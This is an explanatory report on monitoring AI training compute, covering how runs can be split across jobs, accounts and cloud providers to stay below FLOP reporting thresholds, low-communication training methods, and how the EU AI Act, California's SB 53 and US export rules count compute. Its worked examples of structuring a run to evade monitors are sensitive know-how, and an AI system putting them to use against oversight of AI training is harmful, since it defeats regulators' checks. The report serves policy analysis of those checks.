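# Monitoring AI training across jobs: why checks on single chips and single cloud jobs miss coordinated runs

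## Chips, jobs and clusters: what is being monitored

Monitoring AI training means watching the computers developers use to build AI models, so that a government or another overseer can tell who is training what, and on what scale. Much of this monitoring has only been proposed. The proposals, and the laws they would help enforce, tend to be based on the total computation used in one training run, from the first adjustment of the model to the last. But a developer can split a run into several pieces, using chips rented under different accounts or from different companies, so an accurate check on one piece can still miss the run as a whole.

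### Why overseers count computation

The AI models discussed here are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes an enormous amount of data. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, often graphics processors (GPUs). In this field, "compute" means both the chips and the arithmetic they do.

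*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for using compute to oversee AI. Outsiders can detect large collections of chips, suppliers can refuse to sell or rent them, anyone with access can count them, and few companies make them. Training data and a model's abilities are much harder to monitor and restrict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the argument but objects that policies relying on hardware controls assume, without demonstrating, that the controls are technically feasible.

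The amount of compute used in a training run has several advantages as a basis for rules. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) point out that it roughly tracks how capable the finished model will be, that every developer needs it, and that it is an objective number which a developer can estimate before training and others can verify afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Splitting a run mainly weakens the claim about verification, since an outsider who can see only some of the pieces cannot check the total.

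Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to act as a filter that triggers closer review, because compute does not capture every risk and better algorithms can reduce the amount a given model needs. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers could train more capable models below a fixed threshold every year, even without splitting their training runs.

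### Counting FLOP

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (such as an addition or a multiplication) on decimal numbers. A FLOP total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow chip can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer.

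For language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass the software works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute because it produces two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the model's intermediate results, and each set takes about as much compute as the forward pass.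 The GPT-3 calculation leaves out the attention operation, which typically accounted for less than 10% of the total compute in the models it covered.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, as in the estimates in *ÜberWeb* (2026).

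A company that rents out chips normally knows neither N nor D, because both are private to the customer. It can instead estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time in use, and the fraction of the top speed that the job achieves. For example, 5,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

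### Renting chips

Many developers train on chips they rent over a network from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. In this report, *provider* means such a company, although in EU law it means the developer of a model.

A provider's data centre holds many computers, called nodes, each with several AI chips. Fast links join nodes into clusters that can work on one task. A customer requests a number and type of nodes, and management software assigns them, tracks who is using them, and produces the bill. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), customers can pay on demand, by the second or the hour, or reserve capacity for days or months. On-demand capacity can move quickly from one customer to another. In the Amazon deployment that *BOA Constrictor* (2026) reports, a newly rented node took about two minutes to become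 useful for training.

A *job*, which many papers call a "workload", is the piece of work that a customer runs on those chips under one account. Providers keep customers' jobs apart, usually through virtualisation, in which software divides the physical machines into virtual ones, each with its own operating system and its own isolated code and data. For very large training jobs, a customer typically gets whole machines to itself, sometimes as "bare metal", with no layer of the provider's software in between, but the provider still runs the network that connects them. Many customers therefore share the same buildings, network and management system, but each job is closed to the others, and its code and data are also closed to the provider.

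### Training one model on many chips

No single chip could train a leading model in a reasonable time. The method that matters most for split runs is data parallelism, which works like this:

1. Each chip, or each group of chips, receives a full copy of the model. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy receives a different portion of the next batch of training data.
3. Each copy processes its portion and calculates an update, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce its errors on that data.
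4. The copies send their updates to each other and combine them.
5. Every copy applies the same combined update. The copies are now identical again, and the next batch begins.

(Other methods divide the model itself: pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, tensor parallelism divides single layers, and expert parallelism spreads out the parts of a mixture-of-experts model.)

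The fourth step is the most demanding because of how much data the copies exchange. Seferis and Fist note that two copies normally exchange roughly the size of the model in data after every batch. For a model as large as Llama 3, at two bytes per parameter, that is roughly 800 gigabytes per exchange. Developers have therefore traditionally put all the chips for a run in one place and connected them with special high-speed links. Newer low-communication methods, however, let the copies train for many steps between exchanges.

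None of the five steps requires the copies to share a building, an account or a provider. The training works as long as the updates arrive in time. A *coordinated run* is one training run that a developer splits into several jobs that exchange updates or the model's weights.

### Four questions a monitor can ask

A monitor can look for evidence of what a particular chip is doing in the equipment's routine measurements, such as power draw and memory use. Training can be hard to distinguish from other AI work because both consist of basic arithmetic, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) relies on the extra energy that training uses for the backward pass, a computationally intensive step that isn't needed to use a finished model.

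The monitor can also estimate the size of each job from chips and hours, as above, and add up all the jobs under one customer's name to get that customer's total. Heim and colleagues call this sort of estimate compute accounting. They point out that a customer's total is useful even if the monitor doesn't know what the jobs were, because no single job can have used more than that.

The remaining question is whether several jobs are really one run, and correct answers to the other three questions do not help much in answering it. Suppose a rule requires a report on any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Four accounts, spread over two providers and registered to four different companies, each run one job of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the 5,000-chip example. These could be four separate runs, each below the threshold, or parts of a single run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the rule would cover.

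| Question | Four firms train four models | Four accounts train one model |
|---|---|---|
| What is this chip doing? | Training | Training |
| How big is this job? | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| How much has this customer used? | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Are these jobs one run? | No | Yes, with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total |

In the right-hand column, the run is twice the size the rule allows without a report, and each of its jobs is half that size. Measuring each chip more precisely would not change this, because the first three rows are already correct.

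Providers could answer the third question better by checking who really controls each account. In this case they would find one owner behind all four and a total above the threshold. That would help a good deal here, but a customer's total doesn't show whether its jobs belong together. A company might use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year to train forty unrelated models of 5 × 10²³ FLOP each, none of which comes near the threshold. Heim and colleagues make the same point about a single set of rented machines, which could use identical amounts of compute for one large run, several small ones, or serving a finished model to users. Two companies with different owners can also train a model together. A monitor can use customer totals to decide where to look, but to link the jobs it needs evidence of what passed between them, either traffic from one to the other while they ran or weights that one job saved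 and a later one loaded.

The fourth question depends on the first. Seferis and Fist believe detection across jobs is probably feasible, but their method begins by sorting individual jobs into those that might be training and those that could not be. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out the weakness in this step. If a customer can disguise training from the hosting company, the company has no list of suspicious jobs to compare, and the defence against splitting fails. Better chip-level checks are therefore worth having, even though they are not enough on their own.

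The literature has no settled name for work on the fourth question. The obvious candidate, "cluster-level", often refers to facts about equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), for example, uses "verifiable cluster configuration" for ways to establish which chips are physically linked, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report the existence and location of very large clusters. Below, *cluster-level monitoring* means checks on what a set of chips or jobs does together, whether or not they share a building, an account or a provider, while *chip-level monitoring* means checks on one chip or on the single job it runs. The difference matters for limits on how many chips anyone may link into one cluster, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers. The paper acknowledges that a developer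 could divide a run into sub-tasks that each respect the limit but together exceed a compute threshold. This may be difficult to detect unless someone links the records of separate clusters over time.

### Structuring, and more ordinary reasons to split a run

*Compute structuring* means splitting a run into smaller jobs to stay under a compute threshold. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a large deposit into smaller ones so that the bank doesn't report it to the authorities. Seferis and Fist also use the term for disguising a training job as another kind of work. It seems clearer to treat disguise separately, because it hides what a chip is doing rather than which jobs belong together.

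The definition includes a purpose, which equipment records do not show. At best, they show that jobs were coordinated, and developers often coordinate jobs for innocent reasons, mainly the need for electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power, and permission to use it, is hard to get at one site, so large developers spread runs over several. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, although neither company has said how far apart its sites were.

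There are other motives. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, partly to pool enough computing power from many contributors to compete with the big companies. Kryś and colleagues also mention that owners of private data might allow training on it only if the data stays where it is. A developer on a tight budget may add and drop rented machines during a run to get the most out of its money.

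A monitor that finds four jobs exchanging updates therefore has reason to add up their FLOP and check whether the developer reported the total. If so, the developer was not structuring the run, no matter how many sites it used.

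## How several permitted jobs can form one training run

Suppose a rule requires developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10²⁶. The developer rents chips from three providers and runs four jobs at each, with 10²⁵ FLOP per job. Together the twelve jobs exceed the threshold by 20%, but each job is only a tenth of the threshold.

| Records added up | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁶? |
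|---|---|---|
| One job | 10²⁵ | No |
| Four jobs at one provider | 4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Eight jobs at two providers | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Twelve jobs at three providers | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Each provider could count its own four jobs accurately and find nothing to report. Even if two of the providers pooled their records, the total would still be below the threshold.

These are large jobs. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers use for training, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a job of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 chips for that long, and the whole run needs about 35,000. The 40% is realistic, since Meta achieved 38–43% with 16,000 H100s when it trained Llama 3, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training across several clusters.

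The twelve jobs are one run only if something passes between them. A developer can run them one after another, run them side by side with regular exchanges, or do parts of the model's training separately and merge the results. A monitor would have to look for different evidence in each case.

### What passes between the jobs

When jobs run in sequence, the first trains the model for a while and saves a checkpoint. The checkpoint is a copy of the weights, usually with some extra numbers that the training software needs to continue smoothly. The next job loads it and continues training. Developers do this routinely within a single run because hardware fails. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. Splitting a run this way therefore needs no new technique, and the finished model should be as good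 as one from an unbroken run.

When jobs run in sequence, each job passes a single checkpoint to the next and nothing else. The checkpoint is large. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the weights alone take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. But the jobs don't run at the same time, so a monitor that compares the traffic of jobs running today would find no link. It would need records of what each job saved and loaded, kept for as long as the run might last. This method is also slow. Twelve jobs of 100 days each, one after another, take more than three years. To finish sooner, the developer has to use more chips in each job, which makes the job easier to notice.

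When jobs run in parallel, all twelve train copies of the same model at once on different data, and the whole run takes 100 days. The copies have to exchange updates throughout, so data repeatedly passes in and out of every job. In principle, this traffic gives a monitor the most evidence that the jobs are connected, but researchers have also made the most progress in reducing traffic for this kind of training.

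Merging leaves the least evidence because nothing passes between the jobs while they train. Each job starts from the same weights and trains on its own, and the developer then combines the finished weights, for example by averaging them. Developers already use merging to finish a model whose main training is complete. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a group led by Prime Intellect adjusted a newly trained model in 24 separate short runs and made 16 merges of the results. There is less reason to think merging can replace exchanges during the main training. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) calls a single exchange at the end of training sub-optimal.

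A developer can also combine these methods. The INTELLECT-1 team trained copies of the model in parallel, went back to a checkpoint when four of its twelve nodes dropped out at once, and merged several versions at the end.

### Low-communication training, step by step

The best-known method for letting copies train for many steps between exchanges is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard and colleagues designed for groups of chips with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. One round works like this:

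1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, called H, without contacting the others. These are the local steps. The copies gradually drift apart.
3. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the weights it had at the start of the round. The result is a list with one number per weight, which sums up everything the copy learned in H steps.
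4. The copies send out these lists, and the software averages them.
5. The software uses the average to change the weights from the start of the round. This is the outer step.
6. Every copy takes the new weights, and the next round begins.

For M copies, with θ for the weights, steps 3 to 5 are:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all copies of (θ_start − θ_copy)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

If the outer step only subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the average of the copies' weights. For instance, if a weight starts at 0.50 and two copies move it to 0.54 and 0.60, the average difference is −0.07 and the new value is 0.57. DiLoCo's outer step also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked better than simple averaging.

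The number of local steps, H, determines how often the copies communicate. If H is 1 and the software uses the simplest update rules, DiLoCo is the same as ordinary data parallelism. If there is only one round, it becomes a form of merging. A developer can therefore choose a setting between data parallelism and merging.

The copies can train for a long time without contact. Douillard and colleagues varied H, the number of local steps between synchronizations, in a model with 150 million parameters and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Increasing H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

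### How much data an exchange moves

Developers can also compress what they send. The clearest published example is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each participant used at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained locally for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, before each exchange.

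Without compression, the update would contain 72 billion numbers, or 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Covenant software instead divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 14 bits, with 2 for its rounded value and 12 for its position in the block. The compressed update therefore contains about 1.1 billion numbers and takes up about 2 gigabytes. The peer adds most of what it left out to its next update, so that information is delayed rather than lost.

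Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression. This matches a comparison between the 2-gigabyte compressed update and an uncompressed update with four bytes per number, which would take up 288 gigabytes. With two bytes per number, the reduction would be about 73-fold.

Local steps and compression multiply each other's effect, as the average sending rates for one peer show:

| Method | Data sent each time | Time between exchanges | Average rate |
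|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 144 GB | 40 seconds | 29 gigabits per second |
| 30 local steps | 144 GB | 20 minutes | 1 gigabit per second |
| 30 local steps and compression | 2 GB | 20 minutes | 13 megabits per second |

The last rate is about 2,200 times lower than the first, and roughly what a 4K video stream uses. Each peer must also download the other peers' updates. With 20 peers, that is about 38 gigabytes per round, or an average of 250 megabits per second, which a good office connection can handle. Jaghouar and colleagues put the links between nodes in a data centre at up to 3.2 terabits per second, more than ten thousand times as fast.

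A test for fast links between sites is therefore of little use in determining whether they are training one model, because a slow connection no longer rules out a single run. Such a test can still find the cluster inside each site, since the chips working on one copy of the model need fast links to each other. But it would treat the twelve jobs in the example as twelve separate clusters.

In the Covenant report, Lidin and colleagues say that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second for each node. But at that speed, downloading 38 gigabytes would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip, or the real connections were faster. If each exchange did take ten minutes, the chips would have spent only about two-thirds of their time computing, not the reported 94.5%. The run would have taken longer but still been possible.

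The route that traffic takes between jobs matters to a monitor as well as the amount. Each Covenant peer uploaded its update to a commercial storage service, and the others downloaded it from there, so the peers did not connect to each other directly. A provider hosting one of these jobs would see regular traffic to and from a storage company, as it would for many ordinary customers. The nodes that trained INTELLECT-1 communicated over an encrypted private network. In both cases the provider could record the timing and volume of the traffic, but it would need more than a list of direct connections between jobs to work out which ones belonged together.

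### How far this has been shown

The first DiLoCo experiments, in 2023, used very small models of at most 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight copies exchanged updates every 500 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and 500 times as much communication.

It wasn't clear that this would work for larger models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters to test how size affects the results. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was 3.9% worse than ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% worse for the largest. With two copies, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. They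 used these trends to predict results for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and the predictions held, with over 100 times less communication. The penalty for splitting a run therefore seems to shrink as models approach the sizes that thresholds cover, which is bad news for overseers.

Those tests compared training methods under controlled conditions, while INTELLECT-1 was a test on the real internet. Between October and November 2024, 30 contributors trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. Copies of the model exchanged updates about every 38 minutes. A typical exchange took less than two minutes when the nodes were all in the United States and almost eight minutes when they were spread around the world. Even with the worldwide spread, the chips were computing 83% of the time. The team reduced communication 400-fold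 by taking 100 local steps between exchanges and sending one-byte numbers instead of four-byte ones.

By the usual 6ND estimate, INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant-72B used about eight times as much, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, to train on 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind when they published in March 2026. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. Covenant-72B's results are respectable for training over ordinary internet links, but they are at the level of a good open model from 2023.

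Google has since also removed the need for all the copies to keep pace with each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each copy trains at its own speed and sends pieces of its weights to a central synchroniser, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for slow or broken copies. In tests, models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as those from ordinary training. The method also worked with two types of Google chip in one run, even though the slowest copies were 18% behind the fastest. The results for runs with over a million chips come from simulated failures, and the real experiments used thousands of chips.

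In this version, the software divides the weights into 24 fragments and sends one at every step, so a monitor would see light, steady traffic instead of the burst every 20 minutes that Covenant-72B produced. Copies can also join or leave during the run. INTELLECT-1 began with 4 nodes and grew to 14. At least 70 different peers contributed to Covenant-72B, but no more than 20 were counted in any one round. A monitor that checks which jobs are connected on a particular day may therefore find only part of a run.

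Research has continued in the same direction. *Agora* (July 2026) covers training among participants who can join without anyone's approval. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method in which each copy exchanges a small selection of its weights with a few neighbours, so the copies never all exchange data at once. In the paper's tests, this method trained better models with less communication than earlier methods of this kind that sent all the weights.

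The twelve-job example would use about 250 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and far more than any of these runs. Training with twelve copies is plausible, since Google's tests used eight and Covenant used 20. But no published work has tested low-communication training with thousands of chips per copy and a much larger model. Large companies have trained leading models across several data centres, but they can connect their sites with fast private links, so their success doesn't show whether slow links would be enough.

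### One developer or many volunteers

Kryś and colleagues propose separating these runs, which policy discussions often treat as the same thing, by who is in charge. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In *decentralised* training, a community contributes the chips and no one coordinates the work centrally. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* makes a similar division between "organizational" training, such as Llama 3, and "community-driven" training, such as INTELLECT-1.

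Distributed and decentralised runs use largely the same techniques but pose different problems for an overseer. In a distributed run, such as the twelve-job run, one developer decides to split the work, pays for the chips and ends up with the model, so a reporting duty has an obvious person to apply to. The difficulty is finding out that the jobs belong together. A decentralised run may have no such person. Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully decentralised network could train or run a model with no clear point at which a government could step in and stop it.

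That had not happened when they wrote in 2025. They noted that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although some developers had made this their goal. Covenant-72B went further than INTELLECT-1 by letting strangers join without approval, but a validator still scored their updates and chose which to use. Both projects were also run openly. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard that showed its progress, and the Covenant team published its model and coordinated the run through a public blockchain. For now, an overseer can mostly learn about community runs like these from public information. It would be harder to learn about a large run that a single developer had reason to hide.

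### How serious the problem is

The policy writer Dean Ball made an early case that splitting training runs would help to undermine compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from autumn 2024, he considers rules that require data centres to identify customers who use enough compute to train a large model. He argues that anyone who wants to avoid the checks can work out from such a threshold how small each piece of a run must be. He was mainly worried that some actor other than OpenAI or the other leading companies would do this. He also expected decentralised training to improve, because big companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers all stood to gain from it.

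Splitting is only part of Ball's argument. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. But if governments raise the threshold, they miss small models that have become more capable through better methods. Ball gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after GPT-4's release. Some newer models also improve by using more compute when they answer questions, which a training threshold does not count. These objections apply even if nobody splits a run, so even a perfect system for linking jobs would not answer them.

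Ball wrote that nobody knew whether a developer could split a run among data centres owned by different companies, or among different types of chip. Developers have now done both, at least on a small scale. INTELLECT-1 used chips from 30 separate contributors, and Google's 2026 experiments mixed two types of chip.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the opposite case, based largely on interviews with the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They say that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Secretly building a network of smaller sites would cost millions or billions of dollars, and the sites would need so much fibre-optic cable between them that the construction would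 be easy to spot. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group, adds that the ordinary internet is too slow and unreliable for training at the frontier.

The point about cost is strong. The twelve-job run would take about 83 million chip-hours, or roughly $170 million even at $2 an hour, and would tie up about 11,600 H100s at each provider for more than three months. Very few customers could do this, and no provider would overlook orders of that size. The argument about cables looks weaker since Covenant-72B, which came out after the article. If the same compression worked for a model ten times as large, each copy would send about 20 gigabytes per exchange, which would not require new cables. It is still unknown whether the compression would work that well at that size.

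Concentrated ownership of chips helps less when the developer rents them. In the example, all three providers could be among the dozen companies on the government's list, and the government could know about every chip they own, without anyone noticing that twelve of their jobs were one run. The article suggests that a government programme for sharing information among providers could catch a developer who splits a run between them. For rented chips, then, the case that the problem is manageable depends on providers combining their records. Kryś and colleagues, who also consider such sharing important, thought in 2025 that work on customer checks and job monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

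Transformer's article ends with the caveat that reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out, because it needs fewer exchanges between chips than earlier stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports a decentralised run of this kind, in which contributors who could join without permission trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though they could not tell whether the decentralised training was the cause.

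*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed thresholds by spreading a run over many small sites, unless governments add countermeasures such as chip tracking. The study extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so it cannot show that anyone could do this in practice. But the study and the published runs together make it hard to defend a rule that assumes a large run must take place in one large cluster. The main safeguard against a developer who rents chips is currently the cost of the chips, and it gets weaker as compute becomes cheaper.

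## What existing rules add up, and who must do the adding

To add up the pieces of a training run, a monitor first needs a rule that defines the total. Existing laws on AI models count all the computation that went into a model, while most rules on hardware measure how fast a group of chips can calculate, regardless of how long anyone uses them. The definition also determines whose records go into the sum, since a developer knows everything it did to train a model but a provider knows only what it rented out.

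### Laws that count the whole model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are powerful enough to need extra precautions. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, though they can try to rebut the presumption.

The Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to its preamble, this includes initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, if they take place before deployment. The number of jobs, accounts or providers makes no difference, so all twelve jobs in the earlier example would count, however the developer combined them.

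The developer must add up the compute and notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training begins. The guidelines' rough test for a company that builds on someone else's model is that it takes on a developer's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

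California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold. SB 53 explicitly counts the original training run plus any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning six months later, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the threshold, even though neither stage does on its own.

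SB 53 is less clear about models that more than one company trained. It applies to a person who trains a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. A firm that lightly fine-tunes another firm's model has not used that much compute itself, so it seems to fall outside the law. The same wording might exempt two unconnected firms that train one model together using 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, though a court could well treat them as a single developer.

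Under both laws, the authorities depend on what the developer tells them. The Commission can demand documents, and it can put a model in the stricter category on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but it needs a reason to investigate. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information when they release a model and to report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the state how much compute it used. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations, and an employee may be the most likely source of information about a run that a developer has split to hide it.

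Neither law requires a cloud company to report how much computation a customer has used. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a model that the bill covered, and to assess whether the customer planned to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 does not include these requirements.

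### The 2023 order: a model test and a cluster test

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, counted both models and machines. Companies had to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report any cluster that met all of these conditions:

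- The machines stood in a single data centre.
- Network links of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines in the cluster.
- Together they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

Some accounts give the link speed as 300 gigabits per second. That number comes from a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed in September 2024 to make the reporting regular. The proposal raised the speed from 100 to 300, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks. It also dropped the condition about a single data centre, which would have brought in clusters spread over several sites.

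Both speeds are far above what a coordinated run needs. The order's figure is 400 times the average download rate of a Covenant-72B participant, and the proposal's is 1,200 times, so the sites in such a run would have counted as separate clusters under both definitions.

The capacity figure was also very high. Performing 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The twelve-job run takes 100 days, so it needs only about 35,000 H100s and would have stayed below the capacity figure even if the developer had put every chip in one building.

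A rule that requires both tests to be met can miss a coordinated run, as the order's instructions on cloud companies show. The order required Commerce to make American providers report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a model counted only if it both took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a single-site cluster of the size described above. A foreign developer's twelve-job run would have met the first condition but not the second, so no provider would have had to report it.

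Commerce proposed a rule on these foreign customers in January 2024. The rule would have required each provider to report the training runs it knew about, but not to find out what the customer was doing at other companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized either proposal.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The main US hardware threshold now in force comes from export controls meant to limit what certain foreign companies can do with American chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*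 (2026) confirms that this applies even when the company's own office is elsewhere.

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the exception for renting chips to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules. The Bureau repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms did so, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

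The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the Bureau collects public comments. It adds § 744.24 to the US export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power, and that the recipient of that power will be a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau judges each application individually.

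The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre later starts supplying such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the Bureau published the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau requires operators to conduct "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries. If four accounts at one data centre have the same Chinese parent, the operator should find that out and treat them accordingly, which is more than earlier rules required.

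### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of chip power that US export controls use:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the bit length of the numbers

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the equivalent is about 330 chips.

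TPP measures speed, so the rule contains no FLOP total and no time limit. To compare it with the laws on models, one has to assume how long the chips run. At 40% of their top speed:

760 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

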